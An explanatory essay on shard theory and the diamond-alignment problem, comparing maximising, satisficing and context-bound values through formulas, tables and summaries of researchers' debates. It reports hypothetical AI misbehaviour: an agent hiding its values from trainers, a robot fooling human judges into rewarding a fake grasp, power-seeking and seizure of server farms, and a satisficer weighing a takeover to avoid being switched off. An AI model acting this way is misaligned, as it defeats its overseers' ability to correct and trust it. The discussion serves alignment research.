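# Would an AI with a learned diamond value maximise diamonds, settle for enough, or want them only in some situations?

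## What are shards, and what would maximising, satisficing or staying context-bound mean?

Shard theory is a research programme about how learning produces values in people and artificial agents. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started it in 2022 as part of AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue the ends their makers intend. The theory's main claim is that a trained agent has many learned influences on its decisions, rather than a single goal that it carries from one situation to the next. Pope and Turner call these influences shards, and each shard is active in some situations but not others.

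Much earlier work on alignment instead starts from an agent with a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, which takes whatever action has the highest expected value on that ranking. Supporters of the two views disagreed about a toy case. In October 2022 Turner described how fairly ordinary training might produce an AI that values diamonds, becomes able to reason about its own values, and goes on to make an enormous number of diamonds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that this reasoning would more likely destroy the diamond value. Their disagreement leaves open what a diamond value turns into in an agent that also has other values. It might grow into a demand for endless diamonds, become a demand that a finite stock would satisfy, or remain a pull that acts only when diamonds are around.

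### From reflex to plan

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a sequence of online essays, begins with three assumptions about the human brain. First, the fine wiring of the cortex starts out more or less random. Second, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next and corrects its errors, which builds a world model, a stock of concepts and the machinery for predicting what will happen. Third, genes hard-wire a few crude reward circuits, which strengthen whatever thoughts and movements came shortly before a reward. This strengthening is reinforcement learning, and engineers use versions of it to train machines.

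*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a social example of how a shard forms. When a friend smiles, a person's reward circuitry fires, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The result is a friendship shard, a lasting influence on the person's later decisions.

Pope and Turner work through a simpler case in more detail. Suppose the genome wires up a circuit that releases reward when a baby tastes sugar. The baby flails near a pouch of juice, happens to grab it and drinks, and the reward strengthens roughly the rule "if there is juice in front of me, grab it and drink". At this stage the juice shard is a reflex. Later, the pouch is behind the baby. The baby happens to turn round, the reflex makes it grab the juice and drink, and the reward strengthens the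 turning as well as the grabbing. Turning round only helps when the juice is behind the baby, so over many repetitions the turning comes to depend on a belief in the baby's world model that the juice is there. The baby then acquires a crude ability to plan, which means running a possible movement through the world model to see what would follow. The juice shard comes to influence this planning by favouring movements that would bring a pouch into view, so the baby can now look for juice it cannot see.

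On this account, the shard ends up being about juice, not about the reward signal that shaped the baby's habits.

A shard's push for or against a plan is its bid. Pope and Turner think most shards do no planning of their own and push only in ways that have worked before, so a bid need not be deliberate, as a person's would be at an auction. For example, if remembering the taste of juice has tended to lead to a plan to fetch some, reward will have strengthened the remembering. There is no particular reason to expect the juice shard to use a cleverer trick that has never come up, however well it would work. Much else about bidding is unsettled. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP (2023), an interview podcast on alignment research, asked whether the same shard both suggests plans and judges them, Pope declined to guess, because he saw no evidence for preferring one way of dividing the process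 into shards.

A shard's activation context is the set of situations in which it affects choices, as the agent represents them. The essay *broad picture of human values* gives the example of a lollipop shard, which bids for walking to the next room if the person believes there is a lollipop there. It also bids for a salaried career if the person expects the salary to buy a lot of lollipops. A shard can therefore affect choices about anything in the agent's world model. Whether a given shard has such broad influence depends on what its history has made it respond to, and this is central to much of the argument about diamonds.

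Pope's best evidence that human values depend on context is that some people keep Oreos out of reach because they know they would eat them. If these people placed fixed values on eating Oreos and staying fit, they would weigh the two the same way whether or not an Oreo was in view, so hiding it would only deprive them of information. The habit makes sense if their values are shards. Thinking calmly about health activates one set of influences and seeing an Oreo on the table activates another, and the health shards favour plans that keep the Oreo off the table.

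How well the theory describes people in general is less certain. *shard theory is it true for humans*, a later assessment from psychology and neuroscience, compares the emphasis on context to Pavlovian conditioning, but faults the theory for leaving out top-down influences that may make human values less tied to particular situations. Filan gave himself as an example. He is a vegan and orders from a menu according to an abstract principle, however good the meat would taste. Pope called him unusual and suggested that people learn to like symmetry among their beliefs, which can lead them to extend a moral principle to creatures that look nothing like them, such as fish. That is a fair reply, but it implies that a value can apply outside the situations that formed it.

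The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects on different grounds, that many human values are strongly heritable, which is hard to reconcile with a brain that learns them from scratch. This objection matters less for an artificial agent, which starts with much less built in than a newborn. Pope also thinks neural network training is similar enough to learning in the brain that we can learn about machines from the human case.

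### Where the diamonds come from

The diamonds come from an older problem at MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked for a program that would create about as much diamond as an agent physically could, if run on a finite computer far larger than any real one. He chose diamond because it can be defined physically. He defined it as carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and he ranked whole histories of the universe by the total time atoms spend bonded this way (strictly, by the Minkowskian interval, relativity's measure of separation in spacetime).

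Alignment would be hard even if human values were simple. Nobody could write a program to maximise diamonds, even with unlimited computing power. The program would have to identify diamonds under whatever physics turned out to be true, a difficulty that Yudkowsky calls ontology identification. It would also have to reason correctly about a world that contains its own hardware.

Turner adopted the diamond example but relaxed the goal. He wanted an agent that makes a great many diamonds, though it may have other aims and need not make as many as possible. His story even allows the AI to kill everyone, because he is only asking whether training can aim an AI at what its trainers chose. He thought a pure diamond maximiser was "anti-natural" and extremely hard to produce through training. He also thought it was the wrong model for the case people care about, where he would settle for an AI that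 really helps people but has other goals too. His story ends with the shards agreeing on one utility function, in a bargain he calls a values handshake, but that function also includes the agent's other concerns.

Soares objected that Turner had replaced the original challenge, which was to build something that definitely optimises one simple target. The theory was that whoever managed it would have learned how to point a mind at targets in general. Soares allowed that an AI that makes a decent amount of diamond while spending much of its resources elsewhere would be more progress than one that makes a little. He is right that Turner changed the problem, but we can probably still learn something from the new one. If training produces mixtures of values, as shard theory predicts, somebody has to work out what happens to a strong value inside a mixture. Turner's modest aim does not settle that,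 because an agent could overshoot it and become a maximiser, or fall well short of it.

### A score for plans

To tell the outcomes apart it helps to write down how such an agent might choose. Let *p* be a plan, and let *s* be the situation as the agent represents it while it weighs that plan. The plan's score is then a sum with one term for each shard:

score(*p*, *s*) = *a*₁(*s*) · *b*₁(*p*) + *a*₂(*s*) · *b*₂(*p*) + …

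Here *b*ᵢ(*p*) is shard *i*'s bid on the plan, which can be positive or negative, and *a*ᵢ(*s*) is that shard's activation, from 0 (inactive) to 1 (fully active). The agent carries out the plan with the highest score.

Nobody has measured these quantities. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* calls it a "dreadful problem" that there is no way yet to put numbers on the theory's concepts, and Pope and Turner did not specify how bids combine. There is still some support for adding them. On one reading of the theory for neural networks, each active computation adds an amount to the log-probability of the actions it favours, and the network's last layer sums these amounts and converts the totals into probabilities.

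The score steers the agent's behaviour but is not what the agent is after. Pope makes this point about people, who value things in the world rather than their inner ratings of them. They do not want brain surgery that would convince them everything is going fine, even though it would raise those ratings.

We also can't infer much from the fact that a formula fits an agent's behaviour. Pope notes that researchers can replace a neural network with a procedure that minimises an "energy function" and gives exactly the same outputs, yet the energy function reveals no more about the network's preferences than its raw weights did. Similarly, a brick can be described as maximising its compliance with the laws of physics. To be meaningful here, "maximiser" has to describe how an agent's choices respond to diamonds as the agent understands them. The relevant part of the sum is therefore the diamond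 shard's term, *a*(*s*) · *b*(*p*).

In a diamond maximiser, the diamond shard's activation stays at full strength in every situation, and its bid for a plan rises in proportion to the number of diamonds the agent expects from that plan, with no ceiling. Strictly speaking, the diamond term must also overrule all the others. An agent whose chess shard would lead it to give up as many as ten diamonds for a game is therefore not quite a maximiser. But if the chess term has a ceiling and the diamond term has none, the diamond term wins whenever enough diamonds are at stake, and the agent then acts as a maximiser would.

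A satisficer's diamond term is always active too, but it levels off. More diamonds raise the score up to some number, and beyond that number they add nothing. (People also use the word for an agent that stops looking once it finds a plan that is good enough. That is a fact about how the agent searches, and the formula, which simply takes the top score, leaves it out.)

In a context-bound agent, the diamond shard's activation drops to zero, or close to it, outside certain situations. When a diamond is in front of the agent, the shard steers its choices towards the diamond. Elsewhere, other shards determine what it does. The agent doesn't mind that most of the universe contains no diamonds.

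### The table, the warehouse and the asteroid

Suppose each of the three agents faces the same choice and has time today for only one option. It can look at a diamond on the table. It can fix the bad lock on its warehouse across town, which is full, with a million diamonds, and which thieves will otherwise have a one in ten chance of emptying. Or it can launch a mining ship to a distant asteroid, with an even chance of getting the billion diamonds there.

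In this example, the satisficer's level is one million diamonds, the number in the warehouse. The context-bound agent makes a flat bid of 1 for any plan that includes diamonds. Its activation is full for the diamond in view and 0.01 when it thinks about diamonds elsewhere. The count excludes the single diamond on the table, and no other shard affects the decision. The diamond terms are then as follows.

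| Plan | Maximiser (expected diamonds) | Satisficer (expected share of its million) | Context-bound agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the diamond | 900,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Mend the lock | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Launch the ship | 500,900,000 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The maximiser launches the ship, the satisficer mends the lock, and the context-bound agent stays where it is and looks. The satisficer scores launching the ship at 0.95, the average of two equally likely outcomes. If the ship succeeds, the agent has its million whatever the thieves do, which scores 1. If the ship fails, the agent depends on the warehouse, which scores 0.90.

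Small changes to the scenario make the agents harder to tell apart. If the lock can't be mended, the satisficer also launches the ship, because the asteroid serves as a backup and raises its score from 0.90 to 0.95. A limited demand for diamonds therefore doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. If the warehouse is perfectly secure, the maximiser still launches, but every plan gives the satisficer its full million, so its choice depends on its other shards, such as a chess shard if it has one. If the diamond is removed from the table, the context-bound agent gives each remaining diamond plan only 0.01, which almost any other shard can outweigh. Watching an agent make one choice will therefore seldom show which kind of value it has.

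### Broad or narrow, limited or unlimited

The example varies how many situations activate the diamond term and whether the term has a ceiling, which are easy to confuse. Maximisers and satisficers both have a diamond term that is active in many situations, but only the satisficer's has a ceiling. A context-bound term is active in few situations and may or may not have a ceiling.

The agent in the table bid a flat 1, so its value had a ceiling. Suppose instead that it bids the number of diamonds at stake in each plan, which is one for looking, 100,000 for the lock (the expected loss to thieves) and 500 million for the ship. Multiplied by the same activations, these bids become 1, 1,000 and 5 million, and the agent launches the ship. For looking to win, the activation for distant diamonds would have to be below one in 500 million, and a richer asteroid would require an even smaller one. An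 activation "near zero" keeps a value local only if the value has a ceiling, because otherwise a big enough prize can make up for any activation above zero.

In a stranger mixture, the sight of the diamond on the table might keep the shard fully active whatever the agent was thinking about, and the active shard might lead the agent to value diamonds everywhere. While in the room, the agent would resolve to mine the asteroid. On the way to the launch pad, with no diamond in view, it would drop the project.

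Turner's own agent is a mixed case. He describes its diamond shard as a family of subshards, narrower parts that each have their own activation contexts. The subshard for acquiring diamonds is active in most situations and works roughly by expected utility, while the subshard for seeing diamonds is active only when diamonds are nearby. In the room with the table, both would be active, one favouring the ship and the other favouring staying to look. The agent's choice would depend on how strongly training had reinforced each subshard.

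## How does training shape the diamond shard?

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner wanted to show that a very simple technique, rewarding the agent when something good happens, could plausibly give it a strong diamond shard. He warned that many details of his story would turn out to be wrong. He also did not think the story described the most likely route to a very capable AI, because he expected language modelling to matter more than the reinforcement learning he describes.

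### A concept first, then a reflex

In the first stage, a large neural network builds its world model through self-supervised learning, by predicting images, text and other data without any reward. Turner would put more diamonds than usual into the data so that the network learns the concept "diamond". He assumes this concept will roughly match the human one, based on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that the world falls into certain categories that most capable learners will find.

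The engineers then give the network a memory that carries over from moment to moment and an output that moves a robot's body. The robot learns by imitating recordings of people at work in a simulation, then moves to the real world. In some of the recordings, people walk up to diamonds because they want them. The network learns a routine for approaching things. Its diamond concept also gains another use, because it helps the network predict what those people will do.

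The trainers now introduce reward, putting the robot near a diamond and rewarding it for going closer. They use a policy gradient method, which adjusts the network after each batch of behaviour to make rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. Many adjustments would do that, but Turner expects the method to favour changes that are small given what the network already contains, such as a link from the diamond concept to the approach routine. The result is a reflex, roughly "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it".

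A robot that approached any shiny object would earn the same reward, so the trainers also run trials with a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object or some other small object in the diamond's place. The robot loses reward if it approaches any of these. The trainers could also look inside the network and design scenes in which only the diamond concept distinguishes the objects the robot should approach from those it shouldn't. Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 such trials.

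He puts them early because a more sophisticated agent that liked shiny things might avoid the sapphire just to stop the trainers from changing its values. At this stage the agent knows nothing about its training and can't connect its thoughts over time, so if it leaves the sapphire alone, it does so because sapphires don't trigger the reflex.

Turner's agent steers towards whatever it has learned to recognise as a typical diamond, so nobody has to define one. Yudkowsky's version of the problem needed a definition in terms of carbon bonds. Turner thinks some people come to care about diamonds in much the same way as his agent. Doing without a definition makes the shard easier to produce, but what the agent will accept as a diamond then depends on the details of its training.

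### Why every reward strengthens the same shard

A reflex that acts only when a diamond is in view is a context-bound value. To broaden it, Turner adds a curriculum, from walking up to a diamond, through simulated chess, to increasingly hard mazes in the real world. Every task ends with the agent near a diamond and receiving reward, and the agent keeps its memory from one task to the next.

An agent that has been through a few mazes probably expects a diamond at the end of the next one. When it gets there, the update strengthens whatever led it through, including its maze-solving technique and, to the extent that the expected diamond guided its choices, its diamond shard. After a chess game, the update strengthens its chess technique and, again, the diamond shard.

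Turner gives no formula for this, but the score for plans from the previous section yields one. Suppose the agent chooses plans at random, with the odds of each plan growing exponentially with its score. It carries out plan *p* in situation *s*, which it had probability π of choosing, and receives reward *R*. A policy gradient then changes shard *i* as follows:

change in *a*ᵢ(*s*) ∝ *R* · (*b*ᵢ(*p*) − average bid of shard *i*)

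change in *b*ᵢ(*p*) ∝ *R* · *a*ᵢ(*s*) · (1 − π)

The average runs over all the plans the agent might have chosen, weighted by their probabilities. The first line shows that a shard becomes more active in that situation if it favoured the successful plan over the alternatives. The second shows that a shard's bid grows more the more active the shard was. A real network uses the same connections in many situations, so a change from training in one maze carries over to situations the network represents as similar.

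If the curriculum contains ten kinds of task in equal numbers, about a tenth of the rewards can strengthen a maze-solving shard, while all of them can strengthen the diamond shard. Turner concludes that the diamond shard becomes active in most situations and mostly controls the agent. This requires the agent to have the diamond in mind. If it gets through mazes by habit, without representing what lies at the end, the diamond shard is inactive and doesn't affect which way the agent turns. Rewards then don't strengthen the shard until the diamond comes into view.

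Turner also thinks this process protects the diamond concept. As the agent learns more, it may develop stranger and more efficient concepts and start to rely on those instead. But while the diamond concept is already guiding the agent to reward, training does little to strengthen a competing concept, an effect called gradient starvation. In the formula, the agent already chooses the rewarded plan almost every time, so π is close to 1 and both changes shrink towards zero. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, found this plausible but said it could easily turn out not to work that way, and Turner agreed.

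### The shards Turner expects

The same tasks also produce other shards. Gaining power helps with so many of them that the agent comes to pursue it for its own sake, without first working out that power will bring diamonds. The shard for human approval stays weak because few of the rewards depend on approval. A shard for reward itself forms late because the agent has to understand something about its own training before it can act on the thought of reward. Turner also has the agent train on lotteries that favour gambling for more diamonds, which makes it pursue diamonds more aggressively.

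He lists the major shards the agent has at the end of the story, when it has secured itself against value drift and its shards are about to reach a values handshake.

| Shard | What it favours | When it is mainly active |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Acquiring diamonds | Most situations |
| Diamond | Being near diamonds | When the agent can easily bring diamonds close |
| Diamond | Seeing diamonds | When diamonds are nearby |
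| Diamond | Producing diamonds | When materials and technology are nearby |
| Power-seeking | More options, better odds of survival | Most situations, especially when the agent can increase either |
| Reward | A high value in the place where its reward used to be recorded | Where reward was easy to get in the past |
| Games | Playing | When a video game is nearby |
| Games | Winning | During a game |
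| Human approval (weak) | Approval | Near people, in the setting of its early training |

Only two entries are active almost everywhere, acquiring diamonds and seeking power. The rest depend on what is around the agent.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that the training would produce some of the diamond subshards. Because the trainers reward the agent for getting close to diamonds and never for making them, it might not think of making any. It might even come to dislike distant diamonds, which would work against large-scale production. He suggested rewarding the agent for the total amount of diamond in its surroundings instead. Turner was willing to add production to the curriculum but expected an interest in producing diamonds to grow out of acquiring them anyway. He gave himself as an example, since he would like to see Dyson swarms (vast arrays of solar collectors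 around a star) even though nobody has ever rewarded him for building one.

That reply assumes an acquiring subshard, which Wentworth had doubted too. "Acquiring" is a tricky concept for a robot that has only ever walked up to things, especially with no other agents around to take them away. Turner accepted that this might be their real disagreement. It matters because, without the acquiring and producing subshards, the remaining diamond subshards are tied to diamonds within reach or in view, and the agent is much like the one that stayed to admire the diamond on the table.

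### Does learning to think crowd out the diamonds?

Soares argued that a curriculum that stays focused on diamonds produces an unintelligent robot that steers towards them. But if the trainers move the robot to places where it has to think, he argued, the rewards start to promote goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

Turner pointed out that chess and difficult mazes require thought, and that both already end in a diamond. Any task would work if it has a high skill ceiling and a clear end. He agreed that the agent would also pick up other values, but he didn't mind.

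Turner's own argument about credit supports Soares more than this reply implies. Planning and remembering help with chess, mazes and nearly everything else, so every reward reinforces them along with the diamond shard. Turner uses the same reasoning to explain why power-seeking becomes a value. A drive to understand the world could become as broadly active in the same way, but his list of shards doesn't include one. Perhaps habits of thought remain skills that any shard can use and never become motives, but Turner doesn't explain why that would be true of curiosity and not of power-seeking.

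Readers of Soares's reply looked for evidence in human evolution, which "trained" people to leave descendants but also gave them curiosity and a taste for sex. One reader asked whether people therefore stop having children as they grow smarter and more powerful. Another answered that to some extent they do, since birth rates fall with education and income, and contraception lets people have sex without having children. Some people still want large families. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that side-effects of training can take up much of an agent's effort without removing the original aim.

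Turner argues that the curriculum could produce a highly capable agent because the imitation stage supplies good components and reinforcement then finds better ways to combine them. Simple weighted formulas often beat human experts who use the same inputs, because experts tend to be good at noticing what matters but bad at weighing it. One reader thought policy gradients needed far too much data to get much beyond imitation. Turner conceded that his method was inefficient and said he had not tried to make it efficient.

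Soares also expected the agent to end up with goals about glittering things or stones cut in a certain style, and to care about being close to diamonds rather than about diamonds existing. Turner asked why it wouldn't care about both. He still counted a badly formed diamond shard among the main ways his story could fail, but thought fairly simple measures would probably prevent it.

### Rewarding a fake

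Wentworth thought most pieces of the story were basically right but saw one flaw that might be fatal, which is that trainers sometimes reward the wrong thing by mistake. A shard that responds to whatever the trainers actually reward will do better than one that responds to diamonds, because it matches the reward in all the same cases and also when the trainers make a mistake.

Wentworth first argued that the agent would learn to track how its trainers judge. Pope thought this unlikely, since learners find it very hard to infer the hidden causes of what they observe. People find out that they have reward circuits by reading neuroscience, and even neuroscientists don't usually end up living to activate them. Wentworth partly accepted this and narrowed his claim, arguing that the agent need only pick up a simple pattern in its trainers' errors, without understanding the trainers themselves.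 He recalled an experiment in which a robot trained on human judgements learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

Turner suggested that if he remembered to reward the agent 99% of the time for cut gems and 90% of the time for uncut ones, it should just end up slightly keener on cut gems. Wentworth replied that withholding a deserved reward is mostly harmless, and that the dangerous mistake is rewarding the agent for approaching a convincing fake. "Diamonds, and fakes good enough to fool most people" is a natural category, since both end up in the same kind of jewellery, and the network may well have a concept for it before receiving any reward. Contrast cases can't fully solve this, because the trainers can only penalise the fakes they recognise.

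How bad this is depends on how fast a small advantage grows. Wentworth expected a shard's strength to grow exponentially with the number of bits of reward information it gets right. Suppose there are 1,000 rewards, ten of them are for undetected fakes, and each of those ten provides one bit. The "looks like a diamond" shard then ends up about 1,000 times (2¹⁰) as strong as the diamond shard. If strength instead grows in proportion to the number of rewards a shard gets right, the ratio is 1,000 to 990, a lead of about 1%.

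Turner's view was closer to the second. He expected the strength of the diamond value to fall smoothly as mistakes became more common, so that rare errors would create only weak shards. He argued that the agent is not a predictor that gains weight for each correct bit, and that human values don't seem to form that way. He added that his story would probably fail under exponential growth even if the trainers made no mistakes, because a few shards would end up controlling nearly everything. Wentworth later said that the exponential rate was neither obvious nor essential. Training might be long and varied enough that shards which don't fit the rewards perfectly die out. Or the competition between shards might be winner-take-all, in which case a small lead is enough to win.

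The formula for credit supports part of each view but doesn't settle the matter. Activation and bid strengthen each other, so the shard's growth compounds at first. The rate depends on the size of the training steps, and growth stops once the agent takes the rewarded action almost every time. A fake diamond should therefore do much less damage if it appears after the diamond shard is established than if it appears in the first trials.

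Pope answered that neither shard replaces the other. He expected training to leave a huge ensemble of shards, each with a slightly different concept of a diamond. The agent would therefore prefer some diamonds to others. It would probably like cut and polished stones better than giant slabs of pure diamond, since its trainers think of diamonds as ornaments. Wentworth didn't see why an ensemble should help. If several shards share the same error and together have enough weight, they determine what the agent does.

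A simple calculation supports Wentworth when the shards' bids have no ceiling. Suppose the diamond shard and the "looks like a diamond" shard are equally strong and fully active, and each bids the number of objects that satisfy it. The agent has enough material for one diamond or ten good fakes. The diamond satisfies both shards and scores 1 + 1 = 2, while the fakes satisfy only the second and score 0 + 10 = 10. The agent therefore makes fakes, even though its diamond shard has survived intact. If each shard's bid is capped at 1, the diamond still scores 2 but the fakes score only 1, so the agent makes the diamond. An ensemble of shards therefore protects diamonds much better when the bids are capped.

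Turner had another reason to expect the rival to stay weak. Most later rewards would come from tasks such as collecting diamonds in video games or going on quests for them in text adventures, and few of these tasks depend on whether a stone would fool an onlooker. But the diamonds in these games aren't real, so the rewards could strengthen a shard that responds to pictures and descriptions of diamonds. Another reader worried that an agent trained mostly in simulation would come to value simulated diamonds. Ending every task beside a real diamond would reduce that risk.

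### Does the first shard keep its lead?

Much of the story depends on what the agent learns first. Another reader of *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* pointed out that this assumes gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains the network) tends to elaborate shards that already work. It might instead promote every shard that would have helped. The reader noted that a single step strengthens all the inputs that would have contributed to the rewarded result, and nothing obviously favours the one that came first.

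A diamond shard's head start may matter even less in a very large network, where each update changes the connections only slightly, so the order of updates may have less effect. The reader thought such networks might work well because they maintain many hypotheses, each weighted by the evidence for it. In that case, the shard would get no lasting benefit from its head start. But larger networks usually train on more data, which could restore the effect of order. Successful shards might also take over parts of the network from unsuccessful ones, which would let them learn faster and take over still more.

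The reader thought it too good to be true that alignment needs exactly the quirks that separate real training from ideal reasoning. Turner replied that this was no reason to expect failure, and that effective learning methods might well have convenient properties, particularly if people get some of their own good properties from how they learn.

Turner has some evidence that researchers could study the early stages of training in smaller systems. *Let's Agree to Agree* reports that neural networks of different designs learn to classify the examples in ordinary datasets in a similar order, and that stronger networks begin with the same examples as weaker ones. The pattern can disappear on artificial datasets. It also concerns only the order in which networks learn examples, and doesn't show that an early motive shapes later ones, as Turner's argument requires.

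### What happens between reflex and negotiation?

Kokotajlo thought shard theory improved on both of the older pictures, in which an AI is either a rational agent or a bag of crude rules. But he complained that it didn't explain how shards that start as simple rules, such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", become shards that seem to have beliefs and desires of their own and negotiate with one another. Researchers had long wondered how a bag of rules could turn into a rational agent, and he thought shard theory left the same question unanswered for the shards within the agent.

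Turner replied that the hole was "somewhat smaller than you make out, but still substantial". He pointed to the baby's juice shard, which grows from a reflex into an influence on plans. He also doubted that mature shards were quite like rational agents, though he said he was confused about how they are and aren't. At the time he was trying to sketch a program showing how an agent made of shards might plan and reflect.

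In Turner's story, the agent eventually seizes server farms around the world, which no trainer rewarded it for doing. Turner explains that by then the agent has a general planner, which drafts a plan and uses the world model to predict its consequences. The diamond shard changes the draft to increase the number of diamonds expected, so it can support a plan unlike any that has worked before.

This is much more than Pope and Turner expected of the juice shard, which they thought would influence behaviour only in ways that had worked before. The two accounts are compatible if the planner comes up with the plans and the shard only judges the results. But a shard that began by responding to a stone in the room still has to become able to judge any future the planner can describe. The diamond value stays close to the situations in which it formed unless that happens, in which case it can apply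 anywhere and whether it has an upper limit becomes very important.

Richard Ngo, who has written about how values become more systematic, made a similar but sharper complaint. He said shard theory was not really a theory, or even a hypothesis, and mostly restated the common view that neural networks are sets of heuristics. He was interested in how simple heuristics might combine into larger units, and those into still larger ones, with each level more goal-directed than the last. For example, ordinary concern for other people can grow into a thoroughly utilitarian part of someone's mind. He thought Pope and Turner had been so keen to reject the rational maximiser that they neglected how rational agents could emerge from shards.

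Turner said he had not ignored it and had once written about it in some detail. But he had burned out before getting past the introductory material, and he had not yet confirmed that real networks develop several situational shards, so he turned to experiments.

The question was still open in a later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*. One participant called the theory incomplete rather than wrong, and expected the more agentic shards to soon take control from the others. They then noticed that *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, an earlier critical summary, already lists this as one of the theory's assumptions. If that assumption is correct, a shard's share of the rewards may matter less than how early it learns to use the planner, and the power-seeking shard on Turner's list could learn this as early as the diamond shard.

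## Would the agent want as many diamonds as possible, or only enough?

Once the diamond shard can judge any plan the agent thinks of, the agent's choices depend heavily on how the shard's bid changes with the number of diamonds. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, under the heading "Ensuring the AI doesn't satisfice diamonds", Turner describes training that should make the agent prefer larger numbers of diamonds. In December 2022, two months after publishing it, he added his note saying that he was not aiming for a pure diamond maximiser. Many different diamond values would fit both remarks.

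### Two diamonds or a gamble on five

Turner's main tool is a series of lotteries. For example, the agent can have two diamonds for certain or a 50% chance of five, and the trainers penalise the safe choice and reward the gamble. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so an agent that maximises its expected number of diamonds will take it.

Other agents will take it too. Suppose the value of *n* diamonds grows as *n* to the power *a*, where a lower *a* means that extra diamonds matter less and less. The agent gambles if

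½ · 5^*a* > 2^*a*, which means 2.5^*a* > 2, or *a* > ln 2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76.

Here is how some particular values fare.

| Value of *n* diamonds | Two for certain | 50% chance of five | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 2 | 2.5 | Gamble |
| √*n* | 1.41 | 1.12 | Play safe |
| *n* up to three, then flat | 2 | 1.5 | Play safe |
| *n* up to ten, then flat | 2 | 2.5 | Gamble |
| *n* / (*n* + 20), which always rises but never reaches 1 | 0.091 | 0.100 | Gamble |
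| *n*² | 4 | 12.5 | Gamble |

The lottery does exclude some values, possibly including Turner's own. He told Wentworth that he would much rather have a tenth of the reachable universe for certain than a 20% chance of all of it. On a power curve, that preference requires *a* to be below 0.70, so his values would fail his test if they had the same shape at every scale.

But the agent that wants ten diamonds passes, and so does any agent that values each extra diamond equally up to a ceiling above four. Bigger prizes can rule out higher ceilings, but never all of them. If the trainers offer a choice between a million diamonds for certain and an even chance of 2.5 million, they can rule out ceilings up to two million but not higher ones. They would also need millions of real diamonds, given the worry about training on simulated ones.

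The last row of the table shows a different problem. An agent that values diamonds by their square would also choose an even chance of three diamonds or none over a certain two, although that gamble yields only 1.5 on average. If the trainers reward gambling every time, nothing stops the agent's taste for risk from growing until it gets fewer diamonds on average. They could fix this by including bad gambles and rewarding the agent for refusing them, though Turner doesn't mention doing so.

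The agent might also learn nothing about quantity, and instead pick up a habit of choosing whichever option is uncertain. Turner claims only that the lotteries make the agent more like a maximiser in situations it represents as similar, and grants that they may also strengthen its interest in reward. Wentworth thought the effect would depend on exactly how the trainers "give" the agent its diamonds.

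Turner also argues that subshards which pursue diamonds more aggressively will collect more reward, so bids will come to rise strictly with the number of diamonds. That works if the trainers reward each diamond, but in his curriculum they reward reaching one. A subshard that reaches a diamond faster will do better, but one that would have gathered fifty instead of one gets no extra reward. The training probably does produce an agent that prefers five diamonds to two. Whether it prefers a trillion to a billion depends on how the network extrapolates, and neither argument settles that.

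### Enough diamonds or enough thought

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they lack the time and information to find the best option. For example, someone selling a house decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. She may raise the price if good offers come easily, and she lowers it if none come.

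Simon's seller has no limit on how much money she wants. She stops looking because searching takes time and effort. Writers on AI, including those on the forum LessWrong, often use "satisficer" instead for an agent with a limited goal, which may keep searching for the best way to reach it.

An agent with a limited goal can still use enormous resources to reach it. If only its effort is limited, the agent can still want to turn the whole universe into diamond and not yet have thought of a way to do it.

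### The thousand-diamond agent

An agent might want to have at least 1,000 diamonds in a hundred years' time. Its diamond term is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so ending up with more than 1,000 adds nothing. It already has 1,000 diamonds in a vault, but there is a one in ten chance that fire or thieves will empty it.

A second vault with another 1,000, far enough away to face separate risks, raises the chance of success from 90% to 99%. A third raises it to 99.9%. With *k* vaults the chance is 1 − 0.1^*k*, which never reaches 1, so another vault always helps a little. With six vaults, the agent has 6,000 diamonds and still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, described similar behaviour in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), where an agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips obsessively counts the ones it has.

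The agent's other shards can stop it from building more vaults. Suppose each vault uses resources that are worth 0.001 to its chess shard. The third vault adds 0.009 to the diamond term and is worth building, but the fourth adds only 0.0009, so the agent stops at three. If better machinery lowers the value of the resources used per vault to 0.000001, the agent stops at six. That thousandfold drop only doubles its stock of diamonds, which is far more restraint than a maximiser would show. But the restraint comes from the chess shard, and if nothing else in the agent has a use for the resources, it keeps building.

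Vaults also don't protect against a danger that threatens all of them together. If there is a 1% chance that people will switch the agent off and take everything, its chance of success stays below 99% however many vaults it builds. Preventing that could raise its chance of success by up to one percentage point, which is more than a third vault would add.

That seems to give the agent a reason to seize control, but the attempt could fail. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that trying to take over the world would arouse opposition, and that a satisficer might prefer to make modest requests. If there is a 99% chance that people would let this agent keep its 1,000 diamonds, a takeover with a 5% chance of failure is the worse choice. A maximiser doesn't have this option, because people won't give it the whole galaxy. The safety of the limited agent therefore depends on which option is more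 likely to secure its diamonds, and that may change as it becomes more capable.

### Would a satisficer make itself a maximiser?

One way to stop the vault-building is to let the agent settle for less than certainty. Armstrong's satisficer stops once the expected amount reaches its target, so if its target is nine paperclips, it stops when it is 90% sure of having made ten.

Armstrong argued that such an agent has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. Let *U* be the quantity it cares about. Then, leaving aside cases where others punish maximisers for being maximisers,

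expected *U* with a maximiser of *U* in charge ≥ expected *U* with a satisficer of *U* in charge.

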